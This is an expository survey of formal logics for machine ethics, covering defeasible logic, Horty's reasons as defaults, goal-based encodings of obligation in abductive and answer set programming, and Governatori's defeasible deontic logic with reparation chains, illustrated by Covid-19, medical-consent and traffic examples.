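No fact or strict rule settles whether Charly lives on land, so the statement has to meet the three conditions. Rule r1 supports it, since Charly is certainly a mammal, and the opposite is not certain, because no fact or strict rule places Charly in the sea. But the third condition fails, because r2 attacks the statement, r2's premise is a fact, and r1, the only rule on the other side, is not stronger. "Charly lives on land" is therefore not defeasibly provable. "Charly does not live on land" isn't provable either,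 because the only rule for it is a defeater.

The priority does not affect the conclusion in this example. An attack fails only if a *stronger* rule counters it, so r2 would block r1 even if the two were equally strong. If r2 were a defeasible rule, the priority would let a reasoner conclude that Charly does not live on land. Without the priority, the two rules would block each other and leave the question open.

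A conclusion can also hold when no single rule outranks all the opposing rules. Antoniou and colleagues give the example of a platypus, which is a monotreme and has fur (two reasons to call it a mammal) but also lays eggs and has a bill (two reasons against). The monotreme rule outranks the egg rule, and the fur rule outranks the bill rule. Neither favourable rule outranks both opposing rules, but together they override both, so the platypus is presumably a mammal. A moral code can use the same pattern when different considerations outweigh different objections to an act.

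A strict rule makes its conclusion certain only if its premises are certain. When a premise is only presumptive, the rule works like a defeasible one, and an opposing rule of equal rank can block it. For example, a strict rule that says "if the drug would kill the patient, withhold it" makes withholding the drug certain only if it is certain that the drug would kill the patient.

Speed is another argument for the system. Its inventors designed it to be easy to implement, and Antoniou and colleagues mention a program, Deimos, that can answer questions about theories with hundreds of thousands of defeasible rules. *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* reports that the time needed to draw the conclusions grows only in proportion to the size of the theory. This is an advantage over very expressive logics, in which Bringsjord and colleagues expected proofs to be slow. But in the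 propositional version, a rule about all patients counts as one rule for each patient, so a short rulebook can become a large theory.

### Simple oughts as defaults

The examples of whales and birds concern matters of fact. John Horty, whose logic of agency Bringsjord and colleagues used for their hospital, applied default reasoning to obligations in his book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). Dennis and Perea del Olmo take from the book the proposal that a "simple ought", such as "you ought to get vaccinated", is a defeasible statement. It normally identifies the right course of action, but in some circumstances the obligation no longer holds.

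Thomason's review of *Reasons as Defaults*, which has the same title as the book, gives a more exact account. Horty derives oughts *from* defaults, using the default logic devised by the computer scientist Raymond Reiter. A default rule leads from a premise to a conclusion, and if the reasoner uses the rule, its premise is the *reason* for the conclusion. When defaults conflict and no priority decides between them, the theory has several *extensions*, each a consistent set of conclusions that uses as many defaults as possible. Horty offers two definitions of "ought". The first requires a proposition to be in at least one extension, and the second requires it to be in all of them. Only the first allows conflicting oughts.

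In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) describe a simulated agent that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as it can. People wander about, and the agent will push anyone in its way into the water. The agent has two defaults, to wait if someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning, and the rescue default has the higher priority. In the hard case, one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge between the agent and the drowning person, so the agent cannot both wait and attempt the rescue.

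Horty determines what the agent ought to do by finding a set that contains exactly the defaults that pass three tests. A default passes if its premise holds, nothing in the set contradicts its conclusion, and no higher-ranking default whose premise holds contradicts its conclusion. The set containing only the rescue default qualifies. The rescue default's premise holds and nothing outranks it, and it defeats the waiting default, which is therefore excluded. The set containing only the waiting default does not qualify, because the rescue default defeats its only member. The agent therefore ought to attempt the rescue, and its reason is that someone is drowning.

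Without the priority, both sets would qualify, and Baum and colleagues' agent would choose one at random. In Antoniou and colleagues' logic, the two rules would not conflict until the designer added rules stating that each action excludes the other, because "wait" and "rescue" are not direct opposites. A tie would then leave the agent with neither duty.

Baum and colleagues use these oughts to filter the options of a reinforcement learning agent. They also describe a "moral judge", usually a human, who tells the agent what it should have done and why, so it can correct its defaults. They left evaluating this design to later work. A fixed ranking may also be too rigid, because a reason's importance can depend on the situation. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes Horty's variable-priority theories, in which reasons determine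 the ranking as well as the action. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) builds on the same framework and stresses that its inferences are explicit justifications that show which considerations counted and how the agent balanced them. This is close to what Bringsjord and colleagues wanted from readable proofs, so transparency doesn't favour deontic logic over defaults.

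### An ought operator and the Covid-19 rules

Dennis and Perea del Olmo combine Horty's idea with the logic of Antoniou and colleagues. That logic is easy to translate into Prolog, a programming language whose programs are built from facts and rules. They add an operator, written here as O(c, a), for "c ought to do a". As one of their referees remarked, it works like the obligation operator in most deontic logics. This is a modest addition compared with defeasible deontic logic, which has separate rules for deriving obligations.

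The operator requires a change to the test. In the original logic, a rule counts as an attack on "Ms C. ought to go to work" only if it supports the direct opposite, "it is not the case that Ms C. ought to go to work". A rule supporting "Ms C. ought *not* to go to work" would not count, so the program could conclude both that she ought to go and that she ought not to. Dennis and Perea del Olmo call O(c, ¬a) the *ought complement* of O(c, a). They add a fourth condition, that every rule for the ought complement must also be inapplicable or weaker than an applicable rule on the other side. This serves the same purpose as axiom D in standard deontic logic (SDL), although they leave the formal proof for later. If two opposed duties tie, the program derives neither, whereas SDL would produce a contradiction.

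Every rule that concludes with an ought must be defeasible in this system. Someone who believes in an absolute prohibition on torture cannot write it as a strict rule. They can only rank it above every rule that might oppose it, and must do the same for each new opposing rule that anyone adds.

The first case study uses rules from the Covid-19 pandemic:

- Everyone ought to get vaccinated, but someone with a medical reason against the vaccine is not obliged to.
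- Everyone ought to wear a face mask, but someone with an exemption is not obliged to.
- An unvaccinated person ought not to go to work, but a defeater blocks this duty for key workers.
- An unvaccinated person ought not to go to the pub.

Each exception outranks the rule it limits. Neither Ms C. nor Ms L. has had the vaccine. Ms C. is a key worker and has a medical reason not to be vaccinated. The program has no other facts about Ms L.

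| Duty | Ms C. | Ms L. |
|---|---|---|
| Get vaccinated | no, because of the medical exception | yes |
| Wear a mask | yes | yes |
| Stay away from work | no, because of the key-worker defeater | yes |
| Stay away from the pub | yes | yes |

The two exceptions for Ms C. have different effects. The medical exception is a defeasible rule, so the program can derive that she is not obliged to get vaccinated. The key-worker exception is a defeater, so it prevents the program from deriving that she must stay away from work, but does not let it derive that she has no such duty. Permission to go to work is usually defined as having no duty to stay away, so the program cannot derive that she may go. A designer who wants explicit permissions would have to make the key-worker exception a defeasible rule.

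In Ms L.'s case, the operator solves the problem that basic defeasible logic had with the speeding driver. "Ms L. is unvaccinated" and "Ms L. ought to get vaccinated" do not contradict each other, so her being unvaccinated does not cancel her duty to get vaccinated.

### A patient who refuses treatment

The second case study comes from the literature on nursing ethics. Mrs A. is 88 and lives alone. Her haemoglobin has fallen from 12 to 4 in six months, perhaps because her stomach is bleeding, which would be fatal without treatment. Her doctors want to begin with a gastroscopy, an examination of the stomach with a camera. She refuses. They would normally have to respect that, but severe anaemia can impair judgement.

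Dennis and Perea del Olmo write the medical reasoning as a chain of defeasible rules leading from low haemoglobin to anaemia, a stomach bleed and a risk of death. If the patient is at risk of dying, the doctor ought to treat her. A duty to treat creates a duty to examine, and either duty creates a duty to obtain consent. Anaemia suggests that the patient is not in her right mind, in which case the doctor ought to consult her next of kin and her refusal does not count. A living will, a document in which someone refuses a treatment in advance, suggests that she is in her right mind, and this rule takes priority over the one about anaemia. A defeater blocks the duty to carry out a procedure that the patient has refused.

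| Facts entered | Duties reported for the doctor |
|---|---|
| Low haemoglobin, anaemia | Obtain consent, examine, treat, consult next of kin |
| The same, and Mrs A. refuses treatment | The same four |
| The same, and she has a living will | None |

No refusal is on record, so the defeater does not apply and the chain of inference leads to the duty to treat. The presumption that Mrs A. is confused adds the duty to consult her next of kin.

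When Mrs A. refuses, the program is meant to discount her refusal because of her anaemia. The rule that discounts a confused patient's refusal ranks above the defeater, so the duty to treat still holds. Dennis and Perea del Olmo report this verdict, but their proof conditions do not seem to produce it. The refusal is in the program as a fact, and no defeasible rule can overturn a fact. The ranking doesn't help either, because the discounting rule's conclusion, that Mrs A. has not refused, is not the opposite of the defeater's conclusion, that the doctor ought not to treat her. Under the published conditions, the defeater should therefore block the duty to treat, as well as the duties to examine and to obtain consent, which depend on the duty to treat. Only the duty to consult the next of kin would remain.

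The encoding's designers could repair it by entering "Mrs A. says that she refuses" as the fact and adding a defeasible rule that someone who says this has validly refused. The rule about confused patients would then conflict directly with the new rule and could outrank it. If it did, the valid refusal would no longer be provable, so the defeater would not apply and the reported verdict would follow.

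In the variant with a living will, the living-will rule overrides the anaemia rule, so there is no presumption of confusion and no duty to consult the next of kin. Mrs A.'s refusal counts, and the defeater blocks the duty to treat her, which also removes the duties that depend on it. But a defeater cannot create a duty to *refrain* from treatment, so if a doctor treated Mrs A. against her living will, the program would find no breach of duty. Writing the exception as a defeasible rule would produce that prohibition.

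The living-will rule is also a questionable description of the ethics. Mrs A.'s living will matters because she was thinking clearly when she signed it years ago, and that decision has authority even if she is now confused. It doesn't show that she is thinking clearly now. The program reaches the right verdict on treatment partly through a doubtful conclusion about her present state of mind, so its derivation would be misleading as an explanation.

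### Sequence, ends and means

Dennis and Perea del Olmo found other problems themselves. In the first variant, the program lists obtaining consent and performing the examination as two duties, but does not show that consent comes first or that the duty to examine depends on the patient's answer. They considered making consent a premise of the duty to examine. But that would require a separate rule telling the doctor to ask for consent, and they wanted the duty to examine to give rise to the duty to seek it. A referee suggested adding explicit times to the statements, which would work but might make the rules harder for doctors and patients to read.

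Dennis and Perea del Olmo found a different gap when they tried to formalise the debate about vaccine passports. Suppose a government ought to enable international travel, and introducing vaccine passports would enable it. The program does not infer that the government ought to introduce them. A designer can write the link by hand, as in the medical rules, where a duty to treat leads to a duty to examine, but Dennis and Perea del Olmo thought this was artificial for passports. They would like the logic itself to infer O(P, X) from O(P, Y) and X → Y, meaning that if an agent ought to achieve Y and X brings Y about, the agent ought to do X.

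That inference is too strong as it stands, because X → Y makes X a *sufficient* means, and an end may have many sufficient means. If a robot ought to get a patient to the clinic and can take her by lift or by ramp, the inference would give it a duty to use each. Killing a patient also ends her pain, so a duty to end the pain would support a duty to kill her unless another rule blocked it. It is safer to infer duties only to take necessary means, and SDL already supports a version of this through axiom K. If the patient ought to reach the clinic, and it ought to be that she reaches it only if someone unlocks the door, then someone ought to unlock the door. But K does not determine whether the robot should use the lift or the ramp.

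Thomason sees a similar gap in Horty's theory. An agent has to turn its oughts into goals and plans, and several plans may satisfy the same oughts. It cannot just do what all the plans have in common, since the lift plan and the ramp plan might share nothing except leaving the room. It also shouldn't pick one arbitrarily if some are preferable. Dennis and Perea del Olmo suggest combining defeasible rules with a logic of action or with methods for judging the ethics of whole plans.

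### Missing facts and short exceptions

Defeasible logic might help by handling missing facts, by stating exceptions briefly, or both. One way to separate these benefits is to rewrite the vaccination rule for a monotonic logic, so that everyone who has no medical reason against the vaccine ought to get it. If the facts state whether each person has such a reason, the rewritten rule gives the same verdicts as the defeasible pair and differs only in style. But the defeasible program concludes that Ms L. ought to get vaccinated, and a monotonic reasoner could not conclude this from the rewritten rule, because the program's facts don't rule out a medical reason in her case.

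The main benefit Dennis and Perea del Olmo claim is stylistic. When exceptions are written separately, readers don't face a long list of conditions in every rule, and people can add new exceptions without changing the old rules, which helps when guidance changes quickly. This makes the rules easier to maintain, but it doesn't let anyone express more. Antoniou and colleagues prove that every defeasible theory has an equivalent with no priorities, defeaters or facts. These devices also make mistakes easy to overlook. In the treatment case, the priority meant to protect a confused patient has no effect, and nobody could see that from the two rules alone.

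The ability to act when facts are missing makes a larger difference to what a machine concludes, and the case studies rely on it throughout. It also carries risks, since the program treats "nobody asked Ms L. about her health" the same as "Ms L. has no medical problem". Probability theory offers another way to handle such gaps. Sartor objects that people often have no sensible numbers to use, that it makes little sense to give a norm a probability, and that humans are bad at the arithmetic. The arithmetic objection hardly matters for a machine, and Sartor acknowledges that computers handle large networks of probabilities well. His point about norms is stronger, since it makes sense to ask how likely Ms L. is to have a medical reason against the vaccine, but not how likely such a reason is to remove her duty.

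Neither benefit fully solves the problem that nobody can list the exceptions in advance. If the clinic is on fire and no rule mentions fires, the program will still conclude that Ms L. ought to get vaccinated. Defeasible logic makes it easy to add the exception afterwards, but someone has to notice the bad verdict and decide what it shows. Thomason asks how a reasoner could tell whether a case is evidence that a default is wrong or merely an exception to it, and doubts that anyone has a good answer. Dennis and Perea del Olmo suggest learning the priorities from ethicists' judgements, as the earlier system GenEth does. They accept that the verdicts can be no better than the rules and priorities behind them.

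## The case for treating obligations as goals

Dennis and Perea del Olmo added an "ought" operator to defeasible logic, but other researchers think a machine can reason about obligations without one. They rewrite "you ought to do p" as the ordinary statement "either you do p or something worse happens." A program can then treat that statement as a goal and look for the best way to achieve it.

### Anderson's sanction

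The idea is older than its use in computing. In 1945 Herbert Bohnert suggested that the command "do a" is short for "either you will do a or else s", where s is a sanction or some other unpleasant situation. Alan Ross Anderson turned this into a definition of obligation:

O p means □(¬p → s).

p is obligatory when it is necessary that if p does not hold, s does. Anderson at first read s as something like "there is a liability to sanction". This definition is equivalent to Kanger's formula, □(d → p), if s means that someone has failed to meet a normative demand.

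Anderson needs only one axiom about the sanction s, that it is not necessary. Axiom D of standard deontic logic (SDL) then follows. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, the sanction would follow whether p were true or false, so it would be unavoidable, which Anderson's axiom rules out. The same reasoning shows that whatever is obligatory is possible, since an obligation to do the impossible would also make the sanction unavoidable. SDL cannot express this principle because it has no operator for possibility.

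*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) repeats a well-known objection that some obligations, such as being kind to strangers, have no sanction attached. Anderson's definition can cover kindness if s means only "someone has violated a norm", but this brings back the worry about circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even "liability to sanction" may be circular, if being liable means that others are *permitted* to punish you. Circularity matters less to an engineer, who needs a working formula more than an analysis of what obligation is.

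### Beliefs, goals, assumptions and preferences

Kowalski and Satoh (2017), in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, drop the necessity operator too. They use *abductive logic programming*, in which a program searches for assumptions that would make its goals true. Their version has four parts:

- P, a logic program containing the agent's beliefs, as facts and "if" rules.
- G, a set of goals in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some".
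- A, a set of candidate assumptions, including actions that the agent could take.
- <, a preference, where M < M′ means that the situation M′ is better than M.

The program picks some assumptions from A, adds them to P and derives every fact that follows. These facts make up a *model*, and any basic statement outside the model counts as false. A choice of assumptions is acceptable if all the goals are true in its model, and it is best if no other acceptable choice gives a better model. An obligation p that an agent can violate becomes the goal p ∨ s ("p or s"), where s is the worse outcome. Models containing p rank above models containing s.

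Kowalski and Satoh's opening example, given only in words, is that you should wear a helmet if you are driving a motorcycle. They read this as a choice between driving with a helmet and risking consequences worse than the discomfort of wearing one. In symbols, P could contain the fact *driving*, and G the goal *driving → (helmet ∨ risk)*. The candidate assumptions are *helmet* and *risk*, which gives four choices, and a model without *risk* is better than a model with it.

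| Assumptions added | Resulting model | Goal true? | Best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | driving | no | no |
| helmet | driving, helmet | yes | yes |
| risk | driving, risk | yes | no |
| both | driving, helmet, risk | yes | no |

The program therefore chooses the helmet without using a symbol for "ought". If *driving* were an assumption instead of a fact, the rider could also satisfy the goal by leaving the motorcycle at home. If someone has stolen the helmet, the designer removes *helmet* from the candidate assumptions, and the best remaining model is the one with the risk. The goal is still true in that model, so the program can continue reasoning after a breach. Kowalski and Satoh treat Chisholm's paradox in the same way.

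To allow comparison with deontic logic, Kowalski and Satoh also define an obligation O p as holding if p is true in all the best models of the goals. By this definition the rider is obliged to wear a helmet, but she is also obliged to drive, because *driving* is a fact and so is true in every model. They find the same result in an example about a man called Smith. Once the program includes the fact that someone has robbed him, the robbery is obligatory. They admit that this is unintuitive, but reply that nobody has to bring about what is already true, and that satisfying goals matters more than deriving obligations.

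That is a fair reply for a robot deciding what to do next, but less good for a program that monitors others. If the monitor sees a rider without a helmet and updates the framework as Kowalski and Satoh do, riding without a helmet becomes "obligatory", and only the presence of *risk* in the model shows that anything is wrong.

### Penalties in answer set programming

*Answer set programming* applies the same idea with widely used software. A programmer writes rules, and a solver returns *answer sets*, each a consistent set of statements that the rules support. An ordinary constraint eliminates every answer set that breaks it, while a *weak constraint* only adds a penalty, which has a weight and a level. The solver adds up the weights within each level and looks for the answer sets with the smallest total at the highest level, using lower levels only to break ties.

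In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) encode norms on top of a common core of rules, which guesses for each action whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Ordinary constraints then eliminate any answer set in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent omits an obligatory action or performs a forbidden one. A small penalty for each obligation and prohibition keeps the program from adding ones that no norm requires. To add a norm, the programmer writes a higher-level weak constraint that penalises answer sets lacking the obligation. The symbol O appears in the program as an ordinary predicate with no special logic behind it.

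They divide the deontic paradoxes into three groups, according to what goes wrong in SDL, and work through one from each. In Ross's paradox, mailing a letter logically implies mailing it or burning it, so in SDL a duty to mail the letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, which someone could apparently fulfil by burning it. In the encoding, the norm "mail the letter" is a weak constraint of weight 1 at level 2, and each derived duty adds a penalty of 1 at level 1.

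| Duties in the answer set | Penalty at level 2 | Penalty at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 |
| mail | 0 | 1 |
| mail and burn | 0 | 2 |

The solver keeps the two answer sets whose only duty is to mail the letter. In one of them the agent also burns the letter, and a further constraint that nobody can do both removes that set. The encoding avoids the paradox by never deriving a duty to mail or burn the letter. Kowalski and Satoh do derive this duty, but point out that burning the letter would not satisfy the goal of mailing it.

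Hatschka and colleagues choose Plato's dilemma from the paradoxes about conflict. In it, a promise to meet a friend clashes with a child's emergency, and they put the duty to help the child at a higher level. They choose the rules for a holiday cottage from the paradoxes about conditional duties, which also include Chisholm's. There must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. Being by the sea is an exception, so it removes the penalty for having a fence. The rule about white fences has its own penalty, which applies only if there is a fence and the cottage is not by the sea. An inland owner therefore incurs one penalty for a white fence and two for a green one, while an owner by the sea incurs none for a fence of any colour.

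Hatschka and colleagues generalise these encodings into templates for six kinds of obligation, including obligations with exceptions and obligations that arise when someone breaks another obligation. A designer classifies each norm, lists the actions that exclude each other and ranks the norms by importance.

### What designers gain and lose

The designer can use an existing solver, and researchers have spent years making these solvers fast. By contrast, Hatschka and colleagues note, earlier proposals that added deontic operators to answer set programming require users to understand the embedded logic and do some implementation work.

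Treating obligations as goals also lets a designer use one mechanism for duties and for everything else a machine is trying to do. In Kowalski and Satoh's system, a goal can express an agent's own aim, an order from an authority, a social norm or a physical limit. They give the example of colouring a map with as few colours as possible so that neighbouring countries differ. Once a program has found a solution with five colours, it can abandon any partial solution that already needs more, and it can stop at any time with the best map found so far. Kowalski and Satoh doubt that deontic logic could include the preference for fewer colours in a way that helps solve hard problems. A deontic logician could rank possible worlds by the number of colours on the map, but the ranking would not provide a search method.

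Treating obligations as goals makes the language less expressive. Goals cannot contain obligations about obligations, so they cannot express the doubled "ought" that Bringsjord and colleagues used for their hospital robots. Kowalski and Satoh reply that practical users seldom need such sentences. They cite an industry standard for business rules, according to which most rules have a single deontic or modal operator at the front, as in "it is obligatory that customers pay each invoice within 30 days". This is decent evidence about business rules, but moral rules may be more complicated.

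Hatschka and colleagues mention two practical problems. Complicated sets of norms can lead to large programs, and duties to maintain a condition are awkward to encode. A robot that must "see to it that the child stays dry" has to avoid splashing her, but it may also have to keep her indoors because rain is coming, and someone has to write the rules that connect the rain to keeping her indoors.

### Obligations with a price

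A more basic objection is that attaching a price to a breach turns an obligation into an option. In their library example, Kowalski and Satoh rewrite the rule against keeping overdue books as a goal that is met if the borrower either has no overdue book or is liable to a fine. They comment that which alternative is preferable "depends on the agent and the circumstances". A rich borrower halfway through a novel could treat the fine as a rental charge. Kowalski and Satoh also discuss the £50 penalty for misusing the alarm button on the London Underground, and concede that nothing stops someone who perversely wants the penalty from using the rule to get it.

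Some designers want machines to make this kind of trade. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) presents a framework for agents that may have to break a policy to achieve a high-stakes goal. Its planner takes penalties into account and prefers the non-compliant plans with the smallest repercussions. The paper adds that modelling rule-breaking could help policymakers simulate how people really behave. An ambulance robot might well need the ability to break policies, but its choices will be acceptable only if the penalties reflect how serious the breaches are.

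Kowalski and Satoh have a good answer to the objection. Their account of obligation combines the goal "p or s" with a preference for p. Paying a fee can be as good as avoiding it, but when the charge is a fine, the preference ranks compliance higher, so an agent that could have complied but chose to pay has not found the best solution. This answer requires the ranking to express the norm rather than the agent's convenience. But Kowalski and Satoh are neutral about how to specify the ranking, and their comment about the library lets the borrower decide.

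Treating obligations as goals also makes it possible to rule out a violation entirely instead of attaching a penalty to it. Anderson's definition attaches the same sanction to every obligation, whereas the goal-based approach adds an alternative only to obligations that an agent may violate. "Do not steal" can be the goal that nobody ever steals, and a program with that goal will never plan a theft, whatever the reward. But if a theft happens anyway, no model satisfies the goal and the program has no solution. Adding "or the thief is later punished" lets the program respond, but it could then plan a theft if the reward outweighed the punishment.

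Sorting penalties into levels offers a compromise. Suppose a delivery robot incurs a penalty of 3 for driving on the pavement and 1 for each late parcel. If both penalties are on the same level, the robot stays on the road when two parcels would be late but takes the pavement when four would be. If the pavement rule is one level higher, no number of late parcels can outweigh it. The robot can still swerve onto the pavement to avoid hitting a child if the rule against hitting people is on a higher level still. The ranking is rigid, so a designer who later wants a thousand late parcels to count against the pavement rule has to put both penalties back on the same level.

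Gupta and colleagues do not use penalties. They encode an obligation as a constraint on possible worlds, and the program drops the constraint if it detects a violation. Without a penalty, an agent cannot weigh a violation against other benefits. But if a driver ignores a parking fine, the program drops the constraint that required her to pay it, much as it would if she were exempt. A penalty would at least leave a record that she did not do what she should have done.

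Even a suitable ranking does not show which outcomes are wrong and which are merely worse than others. In another of Kowalski and Satoh's examples, an agent must eliminate a threat within a time limit. If a fire starts at 11, putting it out at 12 or at 13 complies with the rule. They remark that, other things being equal, sooner is better. If the preference includes this, every best model has the fire out at 12, and by their definition putting it out at 12 becomes obligatory. Yet a robot that puts it out at 13 has broken no rule, although it has done less than the best. To distinguish violations from merely worse outcomes, the designer has to label them, as Anderson's s does when it means that someone has violated a norm. A machine can choose its actions without that label, but it needs it to report whether it has done wrong.

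## The case for combining the two logics

SDL can describe the joyrider's violation but cannot exempt the driver who is rushing someone to hospital from the obligation. Basic defeasible logic can make that exception but cannot describe the violation. A machine that must handle both kinds of driver needs an obligation operator and conclusions it can withdraw, so some researchers build logics with both.

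### Two ways to build a combined logic

Prakken (1996), in *Two Approaches to the Formalisation of Defeasible Deontic Reasoning*, compared two ways to formalise defeasible reasoning about obligations. One is to design a new nonmonotonic logic specifically for statements about obligation. The other is to add a deontic logic to an existing nonmonotonic logic.

Prakken's example of a specially designed logic was John Horty's work. Horty's *Deontic Logic as Founded on Nonmonotonic Logic* argues that nonmonotonic techniques may suit commonsense reasoning about norms better than the usual modal logic, especially when obligations conflict or depend on conditions. *Deontic Reasoning* (Schobbens, 1996) reports Prakken's conclusion that this approach has inherent limitations that combining the two logics does not have.

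Another reason to combine the two logics is that moral reasoning relies on factual conclusions that may turn out to be wrong, and a logic made only for obligations can withdraw only obligations. In Dennis and Perea del Olmo's medical case, the doctor's obligations depended on the presumption that anaemia had confused Mrs A., which a living will could overturn. A general nonmonotonic logic can withdraw both the presumption and the obligations by the same mechanism.

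Prakken illustrated the combination by extending Reiter's default logic so that its formulas can contain deontic operators. Suppose a promise supports the default conclusion that you ought to meet a friend, and a child's emergency supports the conclusion that you ought not to. Axiom D makes these two conclusions inconsistent, so in SDL every statement would follow. Default logic avoids this by keeping them in separate extensions. If the emergency takes priority, the promise still gives you a prima facie obligation, but it is overridden.

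Other logicians drop axiom D to describe moral dilemmas. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, defend keeping it. They think rationality requires that the obligations in a normative system not conflict, and they rely on the nonmonotonic logic to stop contradictions from spreading. A reviewer of Prakken's *Two Approaches*, on the MaRDI portal, found it odd that an analysis of dilemmas should accept this principle. An analysis of dilemmas can accept it, because there can be a good argument for each of two opposed duties even if no consistent set of conclusions contains both. But this will not satisfy someone who believes that a person in a dilemma really has both duties.

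### Rules that classify and rules that oblige

Guido Governatori and his colleagues chose defeasible logic as the nonmonotonic part. Their defeasible deontic logic has several variants, some of which separate two kinds of rule.

*Regulative* rules state what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, while *constitutive* rules state what counts as what. Prakken and Sartor (2015), in *Law and Logic*, give the example of a ban on smoking in school premises, which needs another norm to establish what counts as school premises. Rulebooks contain many constitutive rules. McNamara and Prakken, in their *Introduction* to deontic logic and its uses in computing, found very few applications of deontic logic to legal knowledge. They suggested this might be partly because many legal concepts, such as "vehicle" and "nationality", are purely definitional.

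*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) applies the distinction to traffic rules. A car must not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right if this is safe. A human driver knows that turning right is a way of proceeding and that squeezing past a cyclist is not safe, but a program needs constitutive rules for both, such as that turning right counts as proceeding and that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

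In Neufeld's version, a theory consists of facts, regulative rules, constitutive rules and a priority relation. A letter on each rule's arrow shows which kind of conclusion the rule produces. If a holds, the constitutive rule a ⇒C b yields the factual conclusion b, while the regulative rule a ⇒O b yields the obligation O b. The proof tags use the same letters, so +∂C b means that b is defeasibly provable as a fact, and +∂O b means that b is defeasibly provable as an obligation.

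The separate tags solve the joyrider problem. "He is speeding" has the tag +∂C and "he does not speed" has the tag +∂O, so the two conclusions do not conflict. A program that derives both has found a violation.

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) discusses a ban on U-turns at traffic lights that has an exception where a sign says "U-turn permitted". If a designer writes the exception as an obligation rule and ranks it above the ban, every driver who sees the sign has to make a U-turn. The paper proposes writing it either as a defeater, which only blocks the ban, or as a permission rule with the arrow ⇒P. A permission rule yields an explicit permission, which other rules can use as a premise. It clashes only with an obligation rule for the opposite conclusion. Two permission rules with opposite conclusions do not clash,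 since a driver may be free to turn and free not to.

They also prove that their system never derives both an obligation to do something and an obligation not to do it, provided that the priorities are not circular and the facts contain no such conflict. Dennis and Perea del Olmo had left the corresponding proof for their own system to later work. The result serves the same purpose as axiom D, but it is a theorem about what can be derived from the rules, whereas SDL assumes the axiom.

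Governatori and colleagues' system does not contain the rest of SDL, however. Its conclusions are single statements or their negations, and an obligation does not automatically extend to what it logically implies. Prakken and Sergot insist that someone who must not kill should be able to infer that he must not kill by strangling. SDL allows that inference, but in the 2012 system the designer has to write an obligation rule for it, such as "if you ought not to kill, you ought not to strangle". Strictly speaking, the system is defeasible logic with deontic operators rather than defeasible logic combined with a full deontic logic.

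This may not bother many users. Prakken and Sartor report that legal knowledge-based systems often encode SDL's links between obligation, permission and prohibition but almost never support its full reasoning power.

### Reparation chains

Many norms also state what to do after someone has broken them. *Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) introduced the connective ⊗ to represent this. The expression B ⊗ C means that B is obligatory and that C repairs the breach if B is not fulfilled. If one norm requires B in situation A, and another requires C when A holds and B does not, the logic merges them into a single norm, A ⇒ B ⊗ C. Further reparations can follow C, since C may not be fulfilled either. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a driver who must not cause damage, must compensate the victim if she does,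 and faces foreclosure if she does not pay.

In the chain B ⊗ C, doing B is a better way to comply than doing C, and the obligation to do B remains in force after someone breaks it. "B or C" would be a poor translation because it would treat the two as equally good.

In the 2012 paper, a later element becomes obligatory when the program has derived every earlier element as an obligation and, for each of them, either the facts don't include it or they include its opposite. If the facts are consistent, this means that every earlier element is obligatory and none is recorded in the facts as fulfilled.

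This condition is weaker than it sounds, because missing information counts as a breach. Governatori and colleagues discuss a contract under which a customer who receives an invoice must pay within seven days, failing that pay 5% interest, and failing that pay 10%. If the program's only fact is that the invoice arrived this morning, the definition puts all three duties in force at once, because no payment is recorded. Yet Governatori and colleagues explain informally that a later duty arises only once someone has violated the earlier one. *Logic of Violations* comes closer to that idea, since the second of its two original norms has the failure of B as a premise. A designer who wants the same result can require the opposite of the earlier element to be among the facts, or add the deadline to the rule.

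Chains also affect who counts as having complied. If the contract consists of three separate rules, a customer who pays late with 10% interest has broken two of them, but if it is one chain, she has complied, though less well than someone who paid on time. Treating the rules as a chain suits contracts and some statutes. Governatori and colleagues encode a section of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act as a ban on credit activity, followed by a civil penalty of 2,000 units. A higher-ranking rule permits licence holders to engage in the activity.

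It suits morality less well. If the chain is "do not assault anyone, or failing that compensate the victim", an attacker who pays has complied with it, so the worry that a penalty turns an obligation into an option returns. But the program still derives the obligation not to assault anyone and can compare it with the fact of the assault, so the breach is visible even if the chain as a whole counts as satisfied. A designer could also keep the two norms separate, which the 2012 system allows, although the merging rule in *Logic of Violations* would join them again.

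### A derivation at a red light

The following small theory adapts Neufeld's traffic example and adds a fine. The facts are that the light is red (*red*), that the car turns right (*right*) and that a cyclist is less than a metre away (*near*). There are five rules:

- c1: right →C proceed. Turning right counts as proceeding.
- c2: ⇒C safe. A manoeuvre is presumably safe.
- c3: near ⇒C ¬safe. Moving this close to someone counts as unsafe.
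- r1: red ⇒O ¬proceed ⊗ fine. At a red light a driver must not proceed, or failing that must pay a fine.
- r2: red, right, safe ⤳O proceed. A safe right turn at a red light is an exception.

The only priority is c3 > c2. The question is whether the driver ought to pay the fine.

| Step | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +∂C red, +∂C right, +∂C near | These are facts. |
| 2 | +∂C proceed | c1 applies, because the car turns right. |
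| 3 | −∂C safe | c3 applies, and c2 is not stronger. |
| 4 | r2 drops out | One of its premises is "safe", which step 3 has refuted. |
| 5 | +∂O ¬proceed | r1 applies, and r2 was the only regulative rule against it. |
| 6 | The obligation is broken | The driver ought not to proceed (step 5) but does (step 2). |
| 7 | +∂O fine | r1 moves on to its next element, and no rule opposes the fine. |

Rule c1 also has the conclusion "proceed", but it does not attack step 5 because it is constitutive. It describes what the car is doing, whereas r1 states what the car ought to do.

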